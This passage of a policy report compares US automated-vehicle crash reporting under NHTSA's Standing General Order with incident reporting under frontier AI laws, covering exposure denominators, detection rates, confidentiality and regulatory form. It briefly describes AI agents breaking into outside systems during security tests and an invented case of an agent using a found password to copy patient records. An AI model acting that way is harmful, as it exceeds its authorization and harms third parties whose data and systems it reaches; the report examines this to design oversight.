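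Chance adds further uncertainty. For a developer that files 10 reports, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18, so B's figure of 2.0 per million is compatible with an underlying rate of about 1 to 3.7 per million, a range that includes A's figure.

The same problem affects trends within one company. If B improved its monitoring and detected 75 per cent of incidents, its reports would rise from 10 to 30 even though its model was no more dangerous. An official who treated the increase as a sign of failure would penalize B for improving its monitoring.

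If officials knew the share of incidents that B detects, they could divide 2.0 by 0.25 to recover the true rate of 8. But B cannot count the incidents it missed, so someone has to estimate that share. An auditor could plant simulated incidents in a developer's logs and see how many its monitoring finds. Officials could also use incidents that outsiders discovered independently. If outsiders found 20 and the developer had already detected 5 of them, its detection share would be about 25 per cent. This second method probably overestimates the share, because outsiders are likely to notice the more conspicuous incidents.

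Even a rough estimate of the detection rate would be useful. If an auditor could say only that B detects between 10 and 50 per cent of incidents, B's true rate would be between 4 and 20 per million, leaving chance aside. A's true rate would be 2 per million if its 80 per cent detection figure were accurate. Officials would then know that B had the higher rate, though not by how much.

### What zero reports can show

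A frontier developer may well file no reports for a year. Statisticians handle such cases with the rule of three, under which, if no incidents occur in *n* sessions, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no incidents. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate *r* per session, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is about e^(−*rn*), which equals 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/*n*, at least one incident would therefore occur in *n* sessions more than 95 per cent of the time.

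But an official sees only the incidents that are reported. If the developer detects a share *d* of incidents and reports a share *s* of those, the upper limit on the rate becomes 3/(*n* × *d* × *s*). Five million sessions without a report put the rate below 0.6 per million if the developer detects and reports every incident. If it reports every incident it detects but detects only 25 per cent of them, the limit is 2.4 per million. At 10 per cent detection, it is 6 per million. If nobody knows the detection share, the absence of reports sets no limit on the rate.

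Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the Level 4 reports up to the end of 2024. They assumed that the press would have covered any that companies failed to report, so detection was probably close to complete. Having no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles puts Waymo's rate below about 6 per 100 million miles, which is a loose limit. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that severe outcomes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles.

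For AI models, the limit would often be looser still. To show that an incident happens less than once in 100 million sessions, a developer would need 300 million sessions without one, or 1.2 billion if it detected only a quarter of incidents. The calculation also assumes a constant rate. A new model may behave differently from its predecessor, so a developer that replaces its model every few months would have to restart the count each time. Incidents may not be independent either, since one attacker can exploit the same flaw in thousands of sessions.

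### Mileage in California

California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report their collisions and annual mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to check how well press coverage reflects the collisions that companies must report. It compares the timing of 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports, with the timing of collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles between January 2019 and February 2025.

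The two sources' monthly counts were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant match. The researchers also classified each month by the apparent state of the risk, such as "rapid expansion". The sources agreed on this classification in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes Tesla incidents and a few from outside California. Still, the mismatch suggests that a state without mandatory reports could not rely on press coverage instead.

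The researchers then divided incidents by mileage for the period from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues took this as a sign that the incidents were due to growth in driving rather than increasing danger. But the evidence for a falling rate is weak. The p-value was 0.274, which means that a trend at least this strong would appear more than a quarter of the time if the rate were not changing. The study is better evidence that a flat count is ambiguous, because without mileage it can't show whether the rate is changing.

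California's mileage figures are also not a safe basis for ranking companies. Lin and colleagues point out that developers choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a company that tests on quiet streets tends to have a better record than one in a crowded city centre. California's older reports also left out driving in other states, and the state has set different reporting requirements for testing and for commercial service.

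### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the main company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. Virginia's letter says that Tesla also publishes national mileage, but Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo that operate highly automated vehicles released very limited figures or none.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles, the most of any peer-reviewed comparison. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the Order's files, with human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data and matched to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to Jang. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80 per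 cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes per mile.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on the Order. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance.

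One objection to this research is that Waymo has a stake in the outcome. Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off between access and independence, since the operator has the best data on its own system but also an interest in what the data show. The IIHS study is useful here because the researchers did their own analysis, although they still had to get the mileage from Waymo. They have submitted the study to a journal, but it has not yet been peer reviewed.

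The IIHS study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

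These figures depend heavily on which crashes the researchers counted. Jang's version of the files contains 455 incidents involving driverless Waymo vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Over 50 million miles, that is about 9 per million miles, more than twice the human rate. But Waymo had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, while people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. The identity in the worked example therefore also applies to human drivers, who report a far smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does.

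To account for this difference, Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures, and also looked separately at severe outcomes, such as air bag deployments, that are less likely to go unreported. The IIHS researchers instead read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes in their final sample, across all companies, met this standard, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars.

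That judgement is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to overlook about 139 for the two rates to match. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to the same kind of reports, and it classified 27 per cent as possibly reportable, which is far too few to make up the difference.

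Other limitations are harder to quantify. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including parts Waymo may not have served, and the researchers did not adjust for time of day. The study also excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, and ends when the fleet had driven less than a third of its total a year later. Together, the studies provide fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on the city streets where the cars operated. This evidence does not extend to the other companies in the files. IIHS found 70 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, Zoox and others, but could not calculate a crash rate for any of these companies.

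### What crash reports can show without mileage

To learn about every ADS operator, Jang studied what kinds of crashes they have instead of how often they crash. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

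For rear-end crashes, Jang used the number of times a vehicle is hit from behind as a rough substitute for mileage, since a car that spends more time on the road has more chances to be hit. Human drivers rear-ended others about as often as they were rear-ended, while driverless cars rear-ended others about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. The method would exaggerate this difference if driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, though Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving at impact.

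This approach cannot show whether a company's cars crash too often, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crash types and still have far too many crashes. The study also used a language model to sort crashes by type, and the model matched the companies' own coded answers only 74 per cent of the time. Jang tested how much such errors could change the two results and found that the single-vehicle result was more robust.

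The study also shows that the Order's files are easy to misread. Fleets often tow a car with only slight damage because it cannot resume driving itself, so a tow-away is not always the "reliable severity proxy" that AAMVA calls it. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt, which Jang estimates explains about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. That part of the difference is a real benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving.

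### Choosing a unit for AI models

A mile is an imperfect unit because a mile of empty road differs from a mile of city traffic, but its length is standard. General-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent. Candidates include users, sessions, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), tool calls (a model's requests to operate other software), hours of agent activity, and sessions in a risky field.

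The choice can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Developer C runs a popular chat assistant and Developer D sells agents that carry out long tasks for businesses. In one year, C's models break into outsiders' systems 60 times and D's do so 30 times, always during computer security work. Both companies detect and report every case.

| Unit | C's use | D's use | C's rate | D's rate | Higher rate |
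|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 million | 1 million | 2 per million | 30 per million | D |
| Sessions | 600 million | 50 million | 0.1 per million | 0.6 per million | D |
| Tokens | 0.6 trillion | 5 trillion | 100 per trillion | 6 per trillion | C |
| Tool calls | 60 million | 1.5 billion | 1 per million | 0.02 per million | C |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 20 million | 60 per million | 1.5 per million | C |
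| Security sessions | 3 million | 0.5 million | 20 per million | 60 per million | D |

D has 15 times as many incidents per user as C, but C has 50 times as many per tool call as D. Each developer could truthfully advertise the rate that makes it look better.

Some of these units are also easy to manipulate. A developer could lower its rate per token by making its model write longer responses, or its rate per tool call by splitting one action into several calls. Rates per user or per session don't account for how much work a model does, because one session could be a single question or an agent's full day of work. Agent-hours account for long tasks better, but a model that becomes twice as fast does twice as much in an hour, so its hourly incident rate could rise even if it makes no more mistakes per task.

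Lin and colleagues argue that exposure is part of the question an evaluation is meant to answer, not a correction to add later. If so, no single unit of exposure will suit every harm. A developer might count break-ins by agents per task in which an agent could reach outside systems, and dangerous medical advice per conversation about health. Counting these tasks and conversations is harder than counting tokens because someone has to classify the use, but the developer could estimate the totals from a random sample.

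Anthropic's review of its security tests shows that calculating a rate is much easier when the developer has a complete list of what its models did. The three break-ins affected six of 141,006 test runs, or about 21 incidents and 43 affected runs per million. Even with a complete list, the rate doubles if one counts affected runs instead of incidents. Neither rate is much use for estimating how often incidents occur among customers, who mostly use the models for other things.

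For open-weight models, usage may be impossible to measure. Abraham and colleagues faced a similar problem with deepfakes, which anonymous users often make with freely available software. As a proxy for use, they counted the "stars" given to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving less weight to older ones. After they adjusted for this and for media attention, incidents appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But people can star a project they like without running it. Abraham and colleagues treat the result as a description of reporting relative to the availability of tools, not as a measure of risk per use.

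### Usage data in the frontier AI laws

SB 53 requires four items in an incident report, and none of them measures how much people use the model. The incident definitions and deadlines in New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act also concern single events. Finding a denominator for incident rates in these laws, or in Illinois's SB 315, therefore means checking whether any separate duties to send regular information about a model specify a unit of measurement and cover internal use.

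In California, this gap could affect the annual summary that Cal OES must publish. If the summary showed two incidents one year and six the next, readers could not tell whether models had become more dangerous, people had used them more, or developers had improved their monitoring. Abraham and colleagues warn that incident reports without context may persuade people that "AI is becoming more hazardous rather than more common".

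A short usage report would address part of the problem. Developers could report sessions, tool calls and agent-hours each quarter, and estimate how much of that use their logs cover. The basic counts should take little work to produce, since companies that charge by the token already measure use for billing. Developers may consider the figures commercially sensitive, but the agency could use them without publishing them.

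### When an investigation matters more than a rate

Officials responsible for preventing catastrophes could reply that they need to understand each incident, and that a rate would add little. For the gravest events, this is largely right. If a model evades its developer's controls and nearly causes a disaster, officials should investigate regardless of whether the developer had a million or a billion sessions that year. Such events are also so few that a rate would be very imprecise. Three incidents in a year are compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8.

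The reply is less persuasive for the more frequent and less harmful events that a broader trigger would cover, such as agents gaining access to systems without permission. It also leaves out how usage data can help an investigation. Suppose a developer's agents break into outside systems 12 times in 100 million tasks. The developer then changes the model, and the agents break in only twice in the following months. If customers had grown wary and given the agents only 20 million tasks in those months, the change may have had almost no effect, because the rate would have fallen only from 0.12 to 0.10 break-ins per million tasks.

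NHTSA can leave mileage out of the Order because it can demand the figures later, as it did from Cruise. Cal OES lacks that power under SB 53's reporting provisions. If an AI law left out usage figures and did not let the agency demand them later, officials could be unable to tell whether a remedy had worked. A drafter should therefore either require basic usage figures from the start or give the agency the power to obtain them when it investigates.

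## Deciding what the public may see

A regulator can use information without publishing it, so the drafter of a reporting rule has to decide separately which parts of a report the public may read. NHTSA made most of that decision in 2021, before it received any reports.

### Three fields a company can withhold

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields on the crash form: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. It publishes the rest, apart from personal details, on the grounds that police records and its own crash databases already make such information widely available. *Hands Off No More* (2021), the law firm Jones Day's guide to the first version of the Order, lists the same three fields, so NHTSA has kept these exceptions through every amendment.

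To withhold one of these fields, a company ticks a box beside it. The portal then brackets the whole answer for the version and the operating conditions. For the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it considers confidential, and if it brackets nothing, the claim is invalid. The company must also email NHTSA's lawyers a letter giving its reasons, a certificate, and two copies of the report, one complete and one redacted. NHTSA asks companies to keep their claims narrow and warns that a request does not guarantee confidentiality.

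NHTSA removes whatever companies claim as confidential from its monthly files before anyone has judged the claim. It inserts a label stating only that the missing text "may contain" confidential business information, according to its *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*. NHTSA says it will keep reviewing these claims to see whether it can release more, but the public sees the redacted version until NHTSA rejects a claim.

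The three-field limit also applies only to the form. When NHTSA asks follow-up questions about a crash, the company can claim confidentiality for any part of its answer. Tesla did this in December 2025 for material on 22 incidents it had reported under the Order, and again in March 2026 for material on eight. Follow-up answers are often more informative than the form, so much of what NHTSA learns about a crash may never reach the public files.

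### Why NHTSA promises no secrecy

The Order's wording reflects a 2019 Supreme Court decision about food stamp data, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 of the Act protects confidential commercial information. A South Dakota newspaper had asked for the amount each store took in food stamps. Many lower courts had applied the exemption only if releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

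The Court did not decide whether information can be confidential without an assurance of privacy. But a company that has received one has a stronger claim to confidentiality, so an agency that wants to publish should avoid giving one. In the Order, NHTSA cites the decision and tells companies that it intends to publish every field outside the three exceptions, with "no assurance to you to the contrary". An AI agency could easily do the same by announcing, before the first report arrives, which fields it will publish.

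### What Tesla withheld

Most of the dispute over redaction concerns Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to withhold every narrative in full. Electrek had earlier reported that Tesla's competitors released their narratives, and that Tesla also hid most details of its Level 2 crashes. Because Tesla files most of the Level 2 reports, its redactions may have removed the explanation of the crash from most of them.

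The public fields showed that Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, were in 14 crashes between summer 2025 and early 2026, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The fields also showed whether a car had hit another vehicle or a fixed object, but readers could not learn from them how the crash came about.

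In May 2026 Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported by then. Electrek concluded from them that the automated system was not at fault in most cases. At least two occurred while a remote operator was driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Without the narratives, a reader could have wrongly blamed the software for those two crashes, and researchers studying the risks of remote driving would have missed them. Keeping the narratives secret had probably made Tesla's software look worse than the full record did.

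Redaction also limits research. The IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers relied on the narratives to pick out police-reportable crashes, which is impossible when the narratives are redacted. Researchers also need the software version to tell whether crashes became more common after an update, and the operating conditions to tell how often drivers used a system in places its maker had not designed it for.

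Tesla's release left open what the public may see about crashes involving Level 2 systems. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons, so the public cannot tell whether the cars stopped because of a software defect, a mechanical fault or a driver's mistake, each of which would call for a different remedy.

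Police records can sometimes supply the missing information. NPR used a public records request to obtain the police file on a crash in Washington State (MPR News, 2025). The file showed that the driver had switched on Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system about two minutes before the crash, and that for more than a minute the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. But a reporter can do this for only one crash at a time and must first find the right police file, which is harder because NHTSA withholds exact crash locations for privacy reasons. Many AI incidents will have no police file.

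### The Washington Post's lawsuit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for fuller data on crashes involving driver assistance. On March 25, 2026, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's version data and narratives, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of rulings on public records. But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing Tesla's answers about operating conditions would cause harm, and had not justified redacting other manufacturers' information. The judge considered the privacy interest in crash locations slight, but wanted more information before deciding whether NHTSA had to release them.

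The judge treated Tesla differently from the other manufacturers because Tesla submitted its own account of how it protects the information. NHTSA had relied on the companies' requests for confidentiality and its own decisions to grant them, which the judge considered insufficient by themselves. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge also accepted that releasing the versions and narratives would harm Tesla competitively.

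NHTSA's past conduct also helped Tesla. The agency had "routinely" granted the company's confidentiality requests, and the judge held that Tesla could reasonably rely on this practice. Tesla had made the same argument in a December 2025 letter about a separate investigation, saying that NHTSA's long history of treating such material as confidential amounted to "at least some assurances". So although the Order warns companies that a claim may fail, years of approvals had much the same effect as the promise NHTSA had tried not to make. An agency that wants to remain free to publish should judge claims individually from the first year and refuse the weak ones, because each routine approval strengthens the next request.

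The same court had already sided with NHTSA in September 2025, in a case about the agency's oversight of Tesla. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the plaintiff argued that the withheld information was not confidential and that releasing it would do no foreseeable harm. Outsiders who want Tesla's crash narratives therefore have little reason to expect help from the courts under the current rules.

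### Arguments over the narrative

Consumer Reports told NHTSA in 2026 that the Order still allows companies to redact potentially critical details. It accepted that some technical specifications may be trade secrets, but wanted "a heavy presumption of transparency" for crashes on public roads because narratives help researchers and the public understand what happened.

Tesla has made the most detailed case for confidentiality. In the Post's lawsuit, it argued that competitors could use the data to assess each version of its software and perhaps count the crashes linked to each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. In its December 2025 letter, it added that hostile people could use the material to smear its brand. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, by contrast, wrote in its 2026 comments that its members support transparency,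 and it did not ask to change the confidentiality rules.

Companies have some reason to keep the software version from competitors, since a record of crashes by version could show them which changes had worked. But safety researchers and buyers need the same comparison. Competitors would learn less from a narrative stating that a car reversed into a pole. A company can bracket a technical detail in that narrative and leave the rest readable, as NHTSA requests in its instructions. Tesla released its robotaxi narratives about two months after the judge accepted that narratives could stay secret, which suggests that publishing them did not seriously threaten its business. The concern about Tesla's brand deserves little weight, because almost any record of a crash could embarrass the company involved.

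NHTSA told its critics that federal law and its own regulations bar it from sharing confidential information, even with state governments. A state official who oversees driverless taxis therefore sees the same redacted file as the public.

### Secrecy in the AI laws

California's SB 53 protects whole reports instead of selected fields. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so developers don't have to mark information as confidential or justify withholding it. The statute also bars Cal OES from including in its annual summary anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Cal OES can share full reports with other public bodies, which makes California more open than NHTSA within government, but it is much less open with the public.

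Cal OES does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received since January 2026. The public has learned about this year's incidents mainly from the companies themselves, outside reviewers and the press. The clearest official information came in August, when a Cal OES official told legislators that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. That statement did not show whether anyone had reported an incident that the law does cover.

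The first annual summary may reveal little when it appears. Few companies train models above SB 53's threshold, so if Cal OES described two incidents and the press had already covered one, readers could probably guess which company had reported it. To preserve anonymity, the agency might have to describe incidents so vaguely that other developers could learn nothing from the summary.

California has a more selective rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers may redact them for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The legislature could have used a similar rule for incidents. Bommasani and colleagues, writing before SB 53, named "public-facing information sharing" as one of the main ways to increase transparency.

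The general public records laws in New York and Illinois protect trade secrets and commercial information whose release would harm a company's competitive position. Under those laws alone, an agency has to justify withholding a report. A blanket exemption like California's removes that requirement, so the main question about the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 is whether either contains one. New York may well have adopted one, because its amendments moved the RAISE Act closer to California's framework.

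The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the incident reports it receives from providers of general-purpose models. The Act's article on these reports does not require anyone to publish them or give a yearly count. People in the EU can request documents from the Commission, which can refuse in order to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

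### Secrecy and candour

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that people disclose more when others cannot use the disclosure against them. Their best example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics voluntarily send NASA accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally cannot use a report against the person who filed it, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents and crimes are not protected. Pilots therefore have a reason to report errors that nobody else noticed.

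NASA publishes incident narratives in a database anyone can search, but removes details that identify the people involved. Under the Order, NHTSA does almost the reverse, naming the company but letting it withhold the narrative from the public. SB 53 keeps both the developer's identity and the narrative from the public, which is more secrecy than aviation needed to obtain candid reports. Anonymity is also easier to provide for hundreds of thousands of pilots than for a handful of AI developers.

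Mandatory reporting weakens one of the usual legal arguments for secrecy. According to FOIA Advisor, the judge in the Post's case agreed with other courts that an agency must show how release would harm a company's business and so discourage others from giving the government similar information. Discouraging companies from sharing is a serious risk when they volunteer information, but the law requires a carmaker served with the Order to report. Tesla's competitors let the public read their narratives and still filed reports.

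However, a law cannot so easily make a company be frank. Its lawyers may approve a shorter, more guarded narrative if they expect journalists to read it. The crash record cannot show how much less candid publication makes companies, because nobody can see what they chose not to write. Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian even though it could have asked NHTSA to keep its narrative confidential, which is a small piece of evidence that secrecy would not solve the problem.

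Aviation also has a mandatory system, in which aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of accidents and the NTSB publishes its findings. The confidential system mostly collects less serious events. An AI regime could similarly publish much of what developers must report and offer a separate confidential channel for near misses and for mistakes that individual employees want to disclose. That channel would need to protect employees from the developer as well as the regulator.

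### Reports that could help an attacker

Publishing incident details is riskier for AI than for driving. A narrative about a car that failed to detect a gate would do little to help a reader cause another crash. But a full account of how someone got a model to help with a cyberattack could serve as instructions, and the same method might work on other companies' models. A report on biological misuse could be even more dangerous.

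Software security has a partial solution. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the maker privately and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. The delay protects users, and the deadline discourages the maker from putting off the repair indefinitely.

A fixed deadline for publication works less well for AI models because some weaknesses have no reliable fix, and a developer cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publication could therefore reveal a method of exploiting the weakness that still works, so the agency needs the power to extend the delay. It should have to review each extension, though, so that information doesn't stay secret indefinitely through neglect.

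Even when a report contains a method that others could copy, the agency can usually publish what happened without revealing how to repeat it. Anthropic's public account of its models' intrusions, for example, showed what type of failure occurred and how serious it was without naming the affected organizations. The need to hide a method is a good reason to withhold prompts and commands, but not the existence of an incident or the developer's name.

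### A worked form

The following form adopts NHTSA's practice of deciding in advance what to make public, and adds a delay for sensitive details. In this invented example, a customer asks an AI agent to test its software. The agent finds a password in a public code archive, uses it to log in to a clinic's booking system and copies 300 patient records before an alarm stops it.

| Field | Example entry | Release | Reason |
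|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer E | Public at once | Too few developers exist for anonymity to hold, and customers need the name |
| Dates of incident and discovery | March 3 and March 10 | Public at once | Outsiders can check whether the report was on time |
| Model and version | Model E-4, February release | Public at once if the model is on sale; otherwise when it goes on sale | Customers can check whether they use it, and researchers can compare versions |
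| Type of event | Unauthorized access to an outsider's system | Public at once | A category from a fixed list reveals no method |
| Harm and current status | 300 records copied; access stopped | Public at once | Other organizations can judge whether to act |
| Short narrative | An agent testing software logged in to a clinic's system with a password it had found | Public later, within 30 days | The agency has time to remove details that would help someone repeat the incident |
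| Failed safeguard and repair | The agent could contact addresses outside the test | Public later, after the repair or at 90 days, unless the agency extends the delay | Other developers can fix the same weakness, but attackers should not learn of it first |
| Usage and log coverage | 2 million agent-hours a quarter; logs cover 70 per cent | Public later, in rounded yearly figures | Readers need context for the counts, but exact figures may be commercially sensitive |
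| Victim and customer | Names of the clinic and the software firm | Regulator only, unless they agree to publication | Naming a victim could attract further attacks |
| Prompts, commands and logs | Full record of the agent's session | Regulator only | The record may contain patients' data and a usable method of attack |

Developers should not be able to claim confidentiality for fields that are published immediately. For fields published later, a developer could request a longer delay but would have to justify withholding each passage, and the delay should end after a fixed period unless the agency renews it.

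Developers would probably object most to publishing the model and version, which is the kind of information Tesla persuaded a court to protect. The objection is weaker for AI models on sale, because their developers already advertise them by name. Publishing the field would reveal only which model was involved in an incident, and customers need to know this when deciding whether to keep using the model.

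## Choosing between an agency order, a rule and a statute

In the United States, a legislature can pass a statute that requires companies to report incidents, or an agency can require reports under powers that an existing statute gives it. The agency can make a rule, which normally means publishing a draft and answering public comments, or it can issue an order to particular companies. NHTSA issued an order. California, New York and Illinois passed statutes, and the EU's AI Act works much like a statute. The choice affects how soon reports arrive and how easily a later government can stop them.

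### The power behind the Order

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (the Safety Act) lets NHTSA use a "general or special order" to require any person to file reports or answer specific questions. This provision, 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), does not mention automation, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) used it to place a continuing reporting duty on a whole industry.

The Order's reporting duty began within two weeks of its issue. NHTSA issued the Order on June 29, 2021, and on the same day asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to approve the paperwork. OMB agreed the next day, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). Companies had to report crashes they learned of from the tenth day after NHTSA served them. Rules take much longer. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington,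 describes 14 rules that NHTSA issued in June 2026 to delete obsolete text from its regulations. Even these took about a year from NHTSA's proposal in May 2025.

NHTSA could also correct the Order quickly. Inside Global Tech noted that the first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive change, but the next two changed what companies had to report and when. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect 40 days after NHTSA issued it, and the third amendment took effect after 53 days. By 2025 NHTSA had read thousands of reports and knew which kinds seldom led to any follow-up. It could not have known this in 2021, and officials running the frontier AI laws cannot know it yet about the reports they will receive.

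This speed also reduced public scrutiny. An agency making a rule has to respond to significant objections, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency doesn't. The public has commented on the Order mainly through the separate process for approving paperwork, which covers whether a collection of information is necessary and how much work it involves. In 2026 this process drew fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most were supportive but also proposed changes. NHTSA answered the comments but rejected most of the proposals because they would alter the Order's scope and nature. It suggested that such points might be raised in a future rulemaking.

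Another drawback of an order is that the government can withdraw it almost as easily as it issued it. The Safety Act allows NHTSA to demand crash reports but does not require it to. An administration that disliked the Order could probably cancel it without the public comment needed to repeal a rule, or let it expire.

### Why the Order survived a repeal proposal

In December 2024, Reuters reported that President-elect Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the Order, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. The team made the recommendation in a document on car policy for the administration's first 100 days and called the data collection "excessive". Sources close to Tesla's executives told Reuters that the company "despises" the requirement and thinks the data could mislead consumers. Tesla accounted for 40 of the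 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had donated more than $250 million to help elect Trump, but it was not known whether he had any part in the recommendation.

In January 2025 Consumer Reports called on the government to keep the Order. In April the Department of Transportation announced it would keep a narrower version. Covington calls the changes modest, and NHTSA says most crashes reportable under earlier versions remain reportable.

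NHTSA probably kept the Order in April 2025 partly because its investigators were using the reports. By December 2024 they had used them in investigations of crashes involving six companies, and repeal would have deprived them of that source. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says that discussions with companies about reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. These figures are NHTSA's own and came too late to explain the April 2025 decision, but they make it less likely that NHTSA kept the Order only for appearances.

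Carmakers and driverless-vehicle developers also had a reason to accept a federal requirement, since repealing it might have led states to write their own. NHTSA made a similar argument in 2026, saying that consistent federal requirements would help replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted relief from Level 2 reporting, but its 2026 comments did not propose abolishing the Order. The narrower Order gave companies some of what they wanted without leaving reporting requirements to the states.

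The effect of public support is harder to judge. Consumer Reports campaigned before the decision, but this does not show that officials acted because of it. AAMVA, which represents the bodies that run vehicle licensing, has also backed the Order, describing it in 2026 as the only current mechanism that gives NHTSA timely, mandatory data of this kind. NHTSA's reliance on the Order and the industry's interest in a national system better explain why the Order survived, because NHTSA has cited both in its own documents. The repeal proposal was only advice from a transition team, so the Order has not faced a president determined to end it.

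### The Order's expiry and the planned rule

The Order lasts for three years at a time. The original would have expired in June 2024, but the 2023 amendment extended it to April 2026, and the 2025 amendment to April 24, 2028. If NHTSA does not extend it again, the duty to report will end without anyone having to argue for repeal.

NHTSA plans to make the duty permanent by turning the Order into a rule, listed on the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM63. The law firm Sidley reported that the proposal would largely codify the Order and might expand what companies must report. Progress has been slow. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, written when the Order was due to expire in April 2026, forecast a proposal for that November. On July 31, 2026, NHTSA was still developing the proposal.

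If a rule codifying the Order took about as long as the deletions of obsolete text, NHTSA would have to propose it by April 2027 to finish before the Order expires. A rule that companies contest would probably take longer. Covington also notes that a 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. If codification counts as a new regulatory action, NHTSA would need ten offsets. It has issued more than ten deregulatory actions this year, but it may prefer to use them to offset other rules.

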